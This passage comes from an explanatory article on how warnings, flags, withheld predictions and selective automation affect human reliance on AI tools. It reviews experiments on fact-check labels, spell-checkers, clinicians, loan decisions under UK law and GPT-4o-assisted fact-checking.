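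She now believes the 32 unmarked false headlines more than before. But her belief in the 18 marked ones has fallen to 10%, so her average belief in false headlines drops from 50% to 42%. Warnings can't raise a reader's average belief in false headlines if she follows Bayes' rule and knows how much the checkers examine and how often they err.

A reader relaxes too much when she assumes that every unmarked headline has passed a check. In this example, headlines that have passed a check are 90% likely to be true. If she believes all the unmarked headlines that strongly, her average belief in false headlines rises to 61%, and she would have been better off without the warnings.

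Similarly, the insurance handler has good reason to check unflagged claims less, but not to assume they're right.

### Two experiments on political headlines

In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines laid out like Facebook posts. For about half the participants, six of the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 (not at all accurate) to 1 (very accurate), false headlines received an average rating of 0.220 from participants who saw no warnings. Warnings lowered the average to 0.187 for marked false headlines and raised it to 0.229 for unmarked ones. They also raised the average for true headlines from 0.530 to 0.542. The warning effect and the implied truth effect were both statistically significant but small, perhaps because the warning was easy to overlook.

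In the second experiment, the warning was a red "FALSE" stamp across the picture, and participants said whether they would consider sharing each story. All 1,568 participants had social media accounts and were willing to share political content. Each person saw 16 true and 16 false headlines. One group saw no labels, and another saw the stamp on 12 of the false headlines. A third group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the true ones.

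| Stories people would consider sharing | No labels | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | n/a | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unmarked | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | n/a | n/a | 46.0% |
| True, unmarked | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

The warnings worked even on false stories that suited a participant's politics. People would share 33.7% of these without labels and 16.7% with a warning. Later research by Cameron Martel and Rand, described by MIT Sloan, found that warnings also reduce belief among people who distrust fact-checkers. The main doubt about warnings is therefore how they affect stories that don't have one.

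In the second experiment, much of the increased belief in unmarked stories was justified. The researchers had told participants that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 16 of the 20 unmarked headlines were true, compared with half of all headlines. Asked afterwards about unmarked headlines, 38.3% of this group said that fact-checkers had verified them. This was not true of every unmarked headline, but at the stated rate of checking it would have been true of 12 of the 20. The experiment shows that warnings made people more willing to share unmarked false stories, but it does not show that they drew an unreasonable conclusion.

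### How many false stories need a warning

Whether the warnings reduce the sharing of false stories overall depends on the share *m* that carries one. If the rates in the table stay fixed, warnings reduce it only when

16.1*m* + 36.2(1 − *m*) < 29.8

This gives *m* > 6.4 / 20.1, or about 32%. It is the same kind of break-even condition as the earlier one for unflagged cases. With 75% of false stories marked, as in the experiment, people would share 21.1% of all false stories. With 10% marked, they would share 34.2%, more than with no warnings. The same calculation for the accuracy ratings in the first experiment gives a break-even point of about a fifth.

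But the rates probably wouldn't stay fixed. The 36.2% figure comes from people who believed that fact-checkers had examined three-quarters of the headlines. If perfect checkers examined only 10%, the chance that an unmarked headline was true would rise from 50% to 53%, rather than to 80% as in the experiment. A reader who knew this would hardly change her mind about unmarked stories. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be smaller when people think most headlines go unchecked.

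People scrolling through social media usually don't know that share, however. The first experiment didn't tell participants how many headlines had been checked, and 21.5% of those asked still thought the unmarked ones had passed. Neither experiment varied only the share of marked stories, so the 32% threshold is more a warning about sparse labeling than a target for platforms.

Delays in applying warnings add to the problem. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked 2017 email indicating that Facebook took more than three days to apply a warning after fact-checkers disputed a story. Until a story gets its warning, the warnings on other stories can make it seem more believable.

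### Tests with labels on AI-made images

Later experiments have mostly found the effect again, using labels that mark content as AI-generated instead of false. In *Implied Authenticity Effect* (2026), Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, half of them with images that AI had made or altered. One group saw three of the six AI images labeled "AI-generated", another saw three labeled "Misleading", and a third saw no labels. The labels lowered the perceived authenticity of the images they marked by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabeled images by about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger survey experiments, with 11,044 people in total, in which partial labeling also made unlabeled content seem more authentic.

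For text, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that labeling some headlines as AI-generated had no significant effect on unlabeled ones, whether people or AI had written them. Labeling some headlines as false also had no significant effect on unlabeled true ones. This was an exploratory test, and an effect as small as the one in the first headline experiment would be easy to miss.

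Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, found a clearer case of people relaxing too much. They asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU to judge whether the claims in news posts were true. The posts had either AI-made or human-made images, and both kinds appeared with true and false claims. An "AI-generated" label therefore didn't indicate whether a claim was true, but people treated it as if it did. When labels were in use, people were better at rejecting false claims beside AI-made images but worse at accepting true ones. They were also more likely to believe false claims beside human-made images. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

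### Errors that a spell-checker missed

Fact-checkers leave some headlines unchecked, but a confidence rule checks every AI answer, including those it doesn't flag. Some confidence in unflagged answers is therefore reasonable, although the check usually comes from the same model that produced the answer. Users of AI tools can also respond to a missing flag by reviewing the answer less carefully. The headline experiments didn't test for this, since they measured only belief and willingness to share.

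Spell-checkers are closer to AI flags in both respects. Dennis Galletta and colleagues asked 65 students to correct a business letter in Microsoft Word 2003, with the spelling and grammar checks on for 37 students and off for the rest. The letter contained equal numbers of three kinds of test item: errors that the software underlined, correct passages that it underlined by mistake, and errors that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out". Across these items, then, flag sensitivity and flag precision were both 50%.

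The researchers divided the students by their scores on the verbal part of a standardized test. With the software on, both groups corrected more of the errors it underlined, and the weaker group caught up with the stronger one. The stronger students did best on the errors the software missed when they worked without it. With it on, they left nearly twice as many of these errors in the letter and did no better than the weaker students. Both groups also spoiled more of the correct passages when the software underlined them.

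The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that, among the study's 33 undergraduates, those with higher verbal scores averaged 5 errors without the software and 16 with it, while those with lower scores averaged 12.3 and 17. The software would have done better on a letter with fewer traps, and each group was small. But the pattern is a reason to worry about skilled reviewers in particular, because they catch the most errors without help and their accuracy would fall the most if they stopped looking.

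The students may have been partly right to relax, since the software found half of the real errors. The experiment can't distinguish justified trust from excessive trust, because the researchers didn't measure how many errors students expected the software to miss. The false alarms may also have drawn attention away from the rest of the letter.

### Learning what a confidence figure means

People might gradually stop relaxing too much if they learned from experience how reliable a signal was. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. On each of 50 trials, participants watched colored dots move for one second, then saw which color an AI had picked as more numerous and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. Each color had the same number of dots, so the dots gave no real clue. The AI was right half the time, and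 people could succeed only by learning what the confidence figures meant.

| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation that converts the AI's stated confidence *c* into the probability *v* that a person gives to the AI being right:

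log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each trial, the model adjusts both numbers in proportion to the difference between *v* and what happened. In the group whose AI was overconfident, *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while *w* rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. Someone with the starting values would think an answer the AI gave with 60% confidence was about 70% likely to be right. By the end, they would think it was about 32% likely.

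People did much worse when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. In that group, 44% still got no more than 60% of the last 20 trials right, compared with under 15% in the other groups. They had learned to ignore the confidence figure but not to interpret it in reverse.

These results are encouraging for tools whose confidence is merely too high or too low. But the signal was unusually good, because a perfect learner could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. People also got immediate feedback on every trial, and Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing.

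With selective friction, people may not get feedback where they need it. If the insurance handler studies only the flagged claims, she may find many of the 60 errors among them but none of the 40 in the unflagged claims. It would then seem to her that unflagged claims are always right.

Explaining how reliable an AI's confidence figures are is a poor substitute for practice. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that the information helped users notice when an AI was badly calibrated, but they then relied on the AI too little and made no better decisions. Improving the figures themselves seems more promising. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI's help, and well-calibrated confidence scores significantly improved the accuracy of their decisions.

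### Marking what someone has checked

The "TRUE" stamps in the second headline experiment tested one remedy. If fact-checkers mark the stories they find true as well as those they find false, a missing label means only that nobody has checked the story. The Bayesian model then predicts no implied truth effect, and the experiment found none. People were less willing to share unmarked false stories than they were with no labels (26.9% against 29.8%). Only 16.0% thought unmarked stories had been verified, down from 38.3%.

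With both stamps, people would share 17.0% of all false stories, marked or unmarked, compared with 21.1% with warnings alone. Overall sharing of true stories also fell slightly, from 44.5% to 43.3%. The drop was largest for unmarked true stories, to 35.2%. The model does not account for that drop, since an unmarked story was as likely to be true as any other. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that people consider more than accuracy when they share, including what their friends will think of them.

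Adding verified labels to stories that fact-checkers have already examined takes no extra work, but covering enough stories to be useful does. Quartz points out that fact-checking is expensive, so the main limit is how many stories can be labeled and how quickly.

An AI tool can use this remedy only if the label is based on something other than the model's own confidence. A green mark for high confidence gives people the same information as a missing flag, and could worsen their tendency to relax too much. The insurance office could instead label claims "confirmed by a handler" if somebody had studied them and "not checked by a person" if nobody had. Colleagues who worked on the claims later would then know which ones had been reviewed. None of the experiments described here tested this wording, and people might stop noticing a label that appeared on most claims.

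### Random audits and planted errors

Reviewing unflagged cases at random supplies the feedback that selective friction removes. The insurance office might require a careful check of 40 randomly chosen claims from its 800 unflagged ones. At two minutes per claim and a 70% catch rate, this would take 80 minutes and find 1.4 errors on average, or one every 57 minutes. That is a slow way to catch mistakes, so the main benefit has to be learning how often unflagged claims are wrong.

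A small audit gives only rough information. If the error rate is 5%, a sample of 40 claims has about a 13% chance of containing no errors, which might falsely reassure the handler even if the checks would catch every error. With 200 claims, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. If the unflagged errors are cancers the software missed, the sample would have to be far larger because such cases are rare.

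Yin and colleagues suggest planting errors to keep workers checking. Audits measure how often the AI is wrong, while planted errors also measure how often people notice. Airports do this in baggage screening, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags and then tells screeners whether they spotted the weapons. The insurance office could plant 40 wrong proposals among its unflagged claims. With the 40 real errors, 80 of 840 unflagged claims would then be wrong, nearly 10%, which is about the same rate as before the tool had flags. A handler who knew this would have as much reason to stay alert as she did then.

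Her extra effort would be worthwhile to the office only if the 40 real errors were costly enough. The office would also have to remove every planted error she missed before it affected a customer.

The office could make the planted errors realistic by copying errors that earlier audits found among unflagged claims. Neither the headline experiments nor the spell-checker study tested audits or planted errors, so the case for using them with AI flags rests mainly on this reasoning and on their use elsewhere.

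## Withholding an uncertain prediction or flagging it

Readers sometimes take the lack of a warning as a sign that a headline is true. People could make a similar mistake under selective prediction, in which an AI tool withholds doubtful answers. A missing answer is not supposed to be evidence about the case, but people may treat it as evidence.

Researchers have mostly evaluated selective prediction by simulation. They collect people's decisions and the AI's decisions separately, then calculate how the two would perform together if people handled the withheld cases. This assumes that people who know the AI has declined to answer will decide as they would without an AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states.

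### Three diagnoses for each patient

The clinicians treated fictionalized versions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe shortness of breath. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition. A patient can have any combination of the three, or none. Each cause has its own standard treatment, so for every case the clinicians decided separately whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids.

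Each clinician worked through nine cases, the first three without AI. On the other six, an AI scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more meant the patient probably had the condition. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and the other 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores.

The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. Of the AI's 135 predictions (three for each of 45 patients), they withheld 28, about 25 of which were wrong. According to the main text, they withheld every wrong prediction, but an appendix puts the accuracy of the other 107 at 91%, which would leave about 10 wrong ones on the screen. That gives a flag sensitivity of about 70% and a flag precision of about 90%, and few working tools could match that precision. The experiment therefore tests how people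 react to a withheld prediction, but not how well a tool could choose which ones to withhold.

The table covers only decisions where the AI's prediction was one of those 28. A missed treatment is one the patient needed but didn't get, and a needless treatment is the reverse.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
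| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Seeing the wrong predictions made clinicians significantly worse on all three measures. Withholding them returned needless treatments to their level without AI, but missed treatments stayed significantly higher. Accuracy partly recovered, to 55% compared with 62% without AI, and the remaining difference was not significant. The researchers compared each AI group only with the cases done without AI, so the five-point gain from withholding was not tested for significance. Each row also comes from a separate statistical model. The 55% may be a little too low, because error rates of 41% and 42% would normally imply an accuracy of 58% or 59%.

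On the 107 predictions that stayed visible, clinicians were right 76% of the time without AI, 81% in the group that saw every prediction, and 83% in the group that had some withheld. Withholding some predictions evidently didn't make people distrust the rest. Weighting the visible and withheld sets by size gives an overall accuracy of roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown, and 77% with some withheld. A simulation would have given nearly 79%, because it would have counted clinicians as right on 62% of the withheld decisions.

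Selective prediction was therefore the most accurate of the three arrangements, though less accurate than a simulation would have predicted. But accuracy counts undertreatment and overtreatment as equal errors, and Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating these patients may do more harm. A hospital that worried mainly about missed treatments would have gained nothing by hiding these 28 predictions.

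### Why a missing score may look like a "no"

Clinicians in the withholding group had to pick the right explanation of the deferral message from three options before they could continue. The right answer was that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". They could have found it by trying each option, and even someone who understood the message might forget what it meant a few cases later.

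Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. If the screen shows a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure, the clinician already has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may not look for a second one. This resembles the earlier example of the doctor who stopped investigating once the AI had settled one question, except that here the AI has openly left the other question unanswered.

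If clinicians took a missing score as a "no", they should have missed more conditions and raised fewer false alarms. Their diagnoses fit this pattern, though neither change was statistically significant. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% without AI to 46% with predictions withheld, while false ones fell from 28% to 21%, so accuracy hardly changed (63% to 62%). These figures come from clinicians' ratings of how likely each condition was, and the accuracy of those ratings was the study's prespecified main outcome. The evidence of harm is therefore weaker on the main outcome than on treatments, where misses rose but needless treatments didn't fall.

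Tiredness or haste may have contributed to the rise in missed treatments, because everyone did the cases without AI first and misses later rose by about the same amount in both groups. Misses did not rise on the predictions that stayed visible, which weakens this explanation, but the AI was usually right on those and could have made up for any decline in participants' own performance.

### Clinicians who had used such tools before

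The rise in missed treatments came almost entirely from the 181 clinicians who said they had never used a clinical decision support tool at work. The 78 who had used one did about as well with the predictions withheld as they had without AI.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, had used a tool | 61% | 52% | 61% |
| Correct decisions, had not | 64% | 52% | 55% |
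| Missed treatments, had used a tool | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Missed treatments, had not | 30% | 43% | 43% |

People who have seen such tools fail may find it easier to treat a missing score as no information. If so, training could help. But the comparison is exploratory. The withholding group included only 37 people with experience, and the researchers did not test the differences for significance. The survey question also covered decision support of any kind, including some that involves no AI.

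Experienced clinicians were older on average, and more of them were men and physicians. Being a physician doesn't seem to explain the result by itself, because physicians as a group missed 43% of treatments when the tool withheld predictions and 32% when they worked without AI. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training, lost more accuracy when they saw wrong predictions (18 points, compared with 10 for physicians) and regained more when the tool withheld them.

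### One question, one answer

An earlier experiment gave a more favorable result. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 images on which the AI's score was too uncertain for it to decide alone. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

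Participants saw 20 images with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction and 20 with both. The figures marked "about" in this table follow from the averages Bondi and colleagues report.

| Accuracy | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral message | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Deferral message | 61.9% | about 59% |

The deferral message significantly improved accuracy, while the prediction significantly reduced it. Bondi and colleagues think people took the message as a sign that an image was difficult and concentrated harder. They did not record how long people spent on each image, which would have helped test this idea.

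Selective prediction may work better with a single yes-or-no question because the screen shows nothing else to distract the person. When the AI withholds its only answer, the person has to start from the image. The clinicians, however, had to interpret a missing score alongside one or two visible ones.

But the two experiments also used different baselines. In the animal study, images without a message appeared among images with messages, so people may have assumed that the images without one were easy for the AI. The clinicians' baseline came before they had heard of the AI. A deferral message could easily be better than no message from an AI that people know is there, but worse than having no AI, in which case both results would be right.

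### Sparing people advice they won't use

A tool can also withhold advice to save effort. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) considers experts who make their own decision before seeing the AI's. Advice can improve such a decision only by contradicting it, and experts take time to work through a contradiction. Most of that time is wasted if the expert is likely to reject the advice anyway. The paper's method therefore estimates how likely each expert is to accept contradicting advice, based on the expert's confidence and the AI's, and withholds the advice when the expected improvement doesn't justify the effort.

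Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question and the AI is 80% likely to be right. Accepting its advice would raise her chance of being right from 20% to 80%. The advice raises her expected accuracy by 30 percentage points if there is a 50% chance that she accepts it, but by only 3 if there is a 5% chance. She may spend just as long thinking about it in either case.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested their method partly by simulation, which is less of a problem in their setting than in the hospital one. Their experts answer before the AI withholds its advice, so withholding it can't influence that first answer. The hospital clinicians, however, saw the deferral message before answering. Recording their own diagnoses first might have prevented some of the missed treatments, but it would have added a step to every case.

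Withholding advice can still affect how people treat later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. They picked an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. For one group, the AI showed "No advice available" on two randomly selected decisions in the middle. The other group received advice every time. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

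| | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted later advice, self-rated experts | 38% | 53% |
| Accepted later advice, others | 73% | 68% |
| Mental burden, self-rated experts (out of 5) | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Mental burden, others (out of 5) | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Withholding seems to have kept the 115 self-rated experts from tiring of the AI. When their first answer was poor, they accepted advice about equally often in both groups before the first gap (61% and 57%). Afterwards, acceptance rose slightly to 67% among those who had gaps and fell to 41% among those who did not. The drop in acceptance among people who didn't consider themselves experts was not significant.

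The lighter mental burden explains only about 2 points of the 15-percentage-point difference in experts' acceptance. The constant advice may also have been unusually tiresome. In cases where the other group saw no advice, people who received it constantly saw a recommendation to switch to a particular good option, even if they had already chosen an equally good one. The paper found no sign that such disagreements caused the decline, but with so few experts it could have missed a modest effect.

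All the advice was sound, so accepting more of it could help people but not hurt them. If the AI were sometimes wrong, the same willingness to accept advice could increase overreliance. The study therefore gives a reason to withhold advice that experts don't need, but it can't show whether withholding protects them from bad advice.

### A yellow flag on a loan application

A tool can show a doubtful prediction with a warning instead of withholding it. In the animal study, people who saw only the AI's prediction were right on 42% of the images the AI got wrong, which is worse than guessing. Adding the deferral message brought their accuracy on these images back to about 50%, so the warning removed most of the harm. But over all the images, people still did about 3 percentage points better with the message alone than with the message and the prediction.

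That was a hard test for warnings, because a prediction that is right half the time can't help anyone answer a yes-or-no question. Uncertain predictions are usually right a little more often. With the entropy threshold of 0.9 described at the start, a calibrated model's flagged predictions are right 50% to 68% of the time.

Sargeant and colleagues compare withholding an uncertain prediction with showing it under a yellow flag in two settings, consumer lending and predicting whether an offender will commit another crime. In both, the outcome being predicted hasn't happened yet. A doctor can order another test when a diagnosis is withheld, but a loan officer can't check whether an applicant will repay. This makes it harder to defend the usual reason for withholding, that people judge doubtful cases better on their own.

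The case for flagging assumes that reviewers have been trained in what the flag means. Sargeant and colleagues describe four possible responses, in which a reviewer accepts or rejects an uncertain prediction that is either for or against the applicant. They give possible reasons for each response but did not measure or simulate how reviewers behave. A loan officer who rejects a favorable prediction, for example, may know something that the model doesn't, or may be prejudiced. Without a figure for how often each happens, the analysis can't show whether flags improve decisions, and Sargeant and colleagues say that this remains uncertain. They cite research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which a few decision-makers improved on an algorithm by overruling it, while most did no better than chance or favored groups that were already advantaged.

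The entropy rule has another limitation in lending. It flags probabilities near 50%, which makes sense if the lender approves everyone above that level, as in the hypothetical example. But a real lender might need to be 90% sure of repayment to make a profit. The rule would then flag an applicant at 60%, whom the lender would clearly refuse. It would not flag an applicant at 89% or 91%, where the entropy is only about 0.5, even though a small error in the estimate could change the decision. Flagging applicants near the lender's own cutoff would direct attention to the cases where it could matter.

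### Unequal flagging under UK law

Models tend to be less certain about groups that appear less often in their training data. Suppose two loan applicants each have an 80% chance of repaying. One has a long credit history, and the model gives 80%, an entropy of 0.72. The other has a short history, and the model gives 60%, an entropy of 0.97. A rule that flags entropy above 0.9 will flag only the second application. If short histories are more common in one ethnic group, the rule will flag that group more often, even though it doesn't use ethnicity.

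Any model may be uncertain about cases with a short history, but its scores may also be badly calibrated for that group. A developer can correct poor calibration only after checking it separately for each group, and Sargeant and colleagues note that such checks are rare.

The main UK law here is the Equality Act 2010. It prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favorably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and generally allows no justification for it. An uncertainty threshold would count as direct discrimination only if it were a very close proxy for the characteristic, which is hard to show. A claim of indirect discrimination is more likely. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at a disadvantage and the organization can't show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate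 aim.

Both designs can disadvantage a group. Withholding sends the group's members to an unaided loan officer more often, which can mean longer waits and less consistent decisions. A flag may bring them extra scrutiny. Sargeant and colleagues argue that a court would find the flag easier to justify. Proportionality depends partly on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. A lender that withholds predictions has an obvious one, since a flag also warns the loan officer but keeps the prediction available.

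This is a plausible argument about fair procedure, but flagging could still lead to a less fair outcome. If loan officers treat a yellow flag as a mark against the applicant, the group with more flags will be refused more often than if the tool had withheld the prediction. A lender could check this by comparing how often officers overrule flagged predictions for each group, and in which direction.

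Public bodies also have a duty to look for such problems. The Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had broken equality law by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The ruling did not require proof that the software was biased. Sargeant and colleagues infer that a public body buying a tool to predict reoffending should ask the supplier about calibration within groups. Private lenders have no equivalent duty to investigate in advance.

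Data protection law creates a different incentive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed restrictions on making decisions entirely by machine, and organizations may now make most decisions this way if they provide safeguards, including a way to contest the decision. The safeguards don't apply where there is "meaningful human involvement", so a firm can try to avoid them by adding a reviewer. A yellow flag makes the review look more meaningful even if the reviewer always agrees with the model. To discourage this, Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording the model's uncertainty, whether a flag appeared, and why the reviewer agreed or disagreed. Having to write down a reason would also make the flag a form of friction in the strict sense.

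### Long runs of similar cases

Selecting doubtful cases for review also changes the mix of cases a reviewer sees. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three common methods for choosing which chest X-rays an AI should hand over to people. The rarer of two classes made up 3% of the training images. When set to hand over about 10% of all cases, the methods handed over between 38% and 48% of the rarer class. In other datasets, where the researchers deliberately made one class rare in training, that class sometimes made up more than 90% of the cases handed over.

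Pesenti and colleagues tested how such a mix affects people by having 226 participants classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. An AI had handed over all the images, and participants never learned whether their answers were right. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three mixes drawn from the same pool. The figures marked "about" follow from the overall averages.

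| Share of smooth galaxies | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 86% |
| 50% | 72% | about 78% |
| 10% | 79% | about 65% |

People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was more common, whereas in many searches for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage, people tend to miss the rare item. Participants seem to have expected a more even mix. When 90% of the galaxies were smooth, they called only about 57% of all the galaxies smooth. They would have called about 67% smooth if they had judged each image as well as people who saw an even mix.

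Pesenti and colleagues compare this to students who change a correct answer on a multiple-choice test because they have already picked "C" several times in a row. As evidence, they report that participants with an uneven mix were less often right when they switched answers after a long run of identical ones. Some of that decline may come from the uneven mix alone. Where most galaxies are smooth, a long run usually consists of "smooth" answers, so the switch is to "not smooth", which is usually wrong. Even if people judged every image independently, the accuracy rates in the table's first row imply that a switch would be right about 64% of the time after a single answer and 43% after five identical ones. The lower accuracy on the common kind is a firmer result because it doesn't depend on the analysis of runs.

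In lending, an uneven mix of good and bad risks among the doubtful applicants could add to the effects of unequal flagging. Suppose a model is unsure mainly about creditworthy applicants from one group and withholds its predictions for them. A loan officer who expects about half of the doubtful applicants to be bad risks would then refuse too many of them, and most of those refused would come from that group.

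Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven. A lender could also give the actual proportions, but it would need to know how past doubtful cases turned out, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Adding some cases the model is confident about to the cases sent for review would make the mix more typical without that knowledge. This would take more of the reviewer's time, though the added cases could also serve as the random audits that show how often unflagged predictions are wrong.

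## Fact-checkers given only the uncertain claims

A tool that withholds or flags its doubtful predictions can still leave every final decision to a person. Under selective automation, the AI decides the cases where its confidence is high, and people decide the rest. Agarwal and colleagues worked out when this should improve accuracy, then tested it with 3,501 people who judged whether statements were true or false.

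### When to let the AI decide

Suppose a calibrated AI gives a probability *x* that a statement is true. If it decides alone, it calls the statement true when *x* is above 50% and false when *x* is below, so its chance of being right is *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The alternative is to show *x* to a person and let her decide. Her chance of being right is *V*(*x*). Automation is the more accurate choice whenever

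max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*)

Some invented figures show how the rule works.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees the probability is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 88% | AI |
| 55% | 55% | 63% | Person |
| 10% | 90% | 84% | AI |

On 100 statements of the first kind, the AI would make 5 mistakes and people would make 12, so automation avoids seven.

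If people reasoned perfectly, automation would never improve accuracy, because they could always copy the AI and *V*(*x*) would never fall below the AI's own accuracy. Automation improves accuracy only when people use the AI's advice poorly. It also saves time, which the earlier threshold rule for careful checks accounts for but this rule ignores.

A designer who knows *V*(*x*) can predict how untried policies will perform if people's accuracy depends only on the probability they receive. For example, if a tool hides the AI's predictions and tells people only that 57% of the statements they are checking are true, their accuracy should be *V*(0.57).

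### Two rounds of fact-checking

The statements came from a database of sentences about facts in Wikipedia, and about 65% of them were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access. To calibrate it, the researchers sorted its raw scores into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of true statements in its group. Participants could search the web, and after each statement they learned whether it was true. They earned 35 cents per correct answer plus a chance at $20.

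In the first round, in July 2024, 1,501 people in the US judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%). They did better than the AI where it was unsure, with 62% accuracy when it gave a probability of 50%, but worse when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%.

*A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024) reports a second round that tested five policies registered in advance. That September, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each policy, in random order. The table gives average times over all statements, counting automated ones as zero.

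| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Seconds of human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident statements; people see its prediction on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |
| AI decides confident statements; people see no prediction on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
| People decide everything and see the exact prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
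| People decide everything without predictions | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |

The first policy was significantly more accurate than both the AI alone (by 1.6 percentage points) and people who saw every prediction (by 2.6 points). It also took less than half as much human time as having people decide everything.

These gains are small, but there was limited room for larger ones. Calling every statement true would have scored about 65%, and some of the database's answers were doubtful. When the researchers reviewed 50 statements, they disagreed with the recorded answer on three and could not settle three others.

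The forecasts were close, though people without predictions did 1.6 points better than expected. Statements the AI is confident about are probably a little easier for people too, so the assumption behind *V*(*x*) is not exactly right.

Under the three-level policy, people saw only an average probability of 24%, 57% or 81%, and they did as well as people who saw the exact figure. This suggests that simple flags can work.

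### Less effort on confident predictions

In the first round, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. Some of that difference could be because the statements were easier. The second round is a better test because it compares people who saw the predictions with people who judged the same kinds of statement without them. The last column estimates how often people would have been right using only what they knew or found themselves.

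| AI's probability | Change in time | Change in use of outside sources | Change in accuracy of people's own evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | −4.4 seconds | −7.4 points | −2.7 points |
| 25% to 75% | −1.0 second | −2.9 points | +0.2 points |
| Above 75% | −7.0 seconds | −10.6 points | −0.3 points |

People relaxed when the AI was confident, as critics of flags fear. This did little harm except when the AI was confident that a statement was false. Those predictions were rare, which may have given them a larger effect on what people believed.

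People did not redirect the time they saved to the uncertain statements, and they consulted outside sources slightly less often on those too. Selective friction is supposed to move attention to doubtful cases, but displaying a probability was not enough to do that here.

### Too much faith in their own evidence

People did worse than a confident AI partly because their effort dropped and partly because they were overconfident. Of the statements they rated certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated certainly true, 16% were false.

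Someone who overrules good advice may be trusting her own evidence too much or the AI too little. To separate the two, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how people combined the two sources. A simplified version of the result uses odds:

odds that a statement is true = (AI's odds)^0.8 × (odds from the person's own evidence)^1.6

If half the statements are true and the two sources are independent, a perfect reasoner would use an exponent of 1 on the odds from each source. Suppose the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, which is odds of 4 to 1, and a quick search puts it at 30%, or 3 to 7. Multiplying these gives odds of 1.7 to 1, or a 63% chance, so a perfect reasoner calls the statement true. With the participants' exponents, the odds are 0.78 to 1, or a 44% chance, so the person calls it false.

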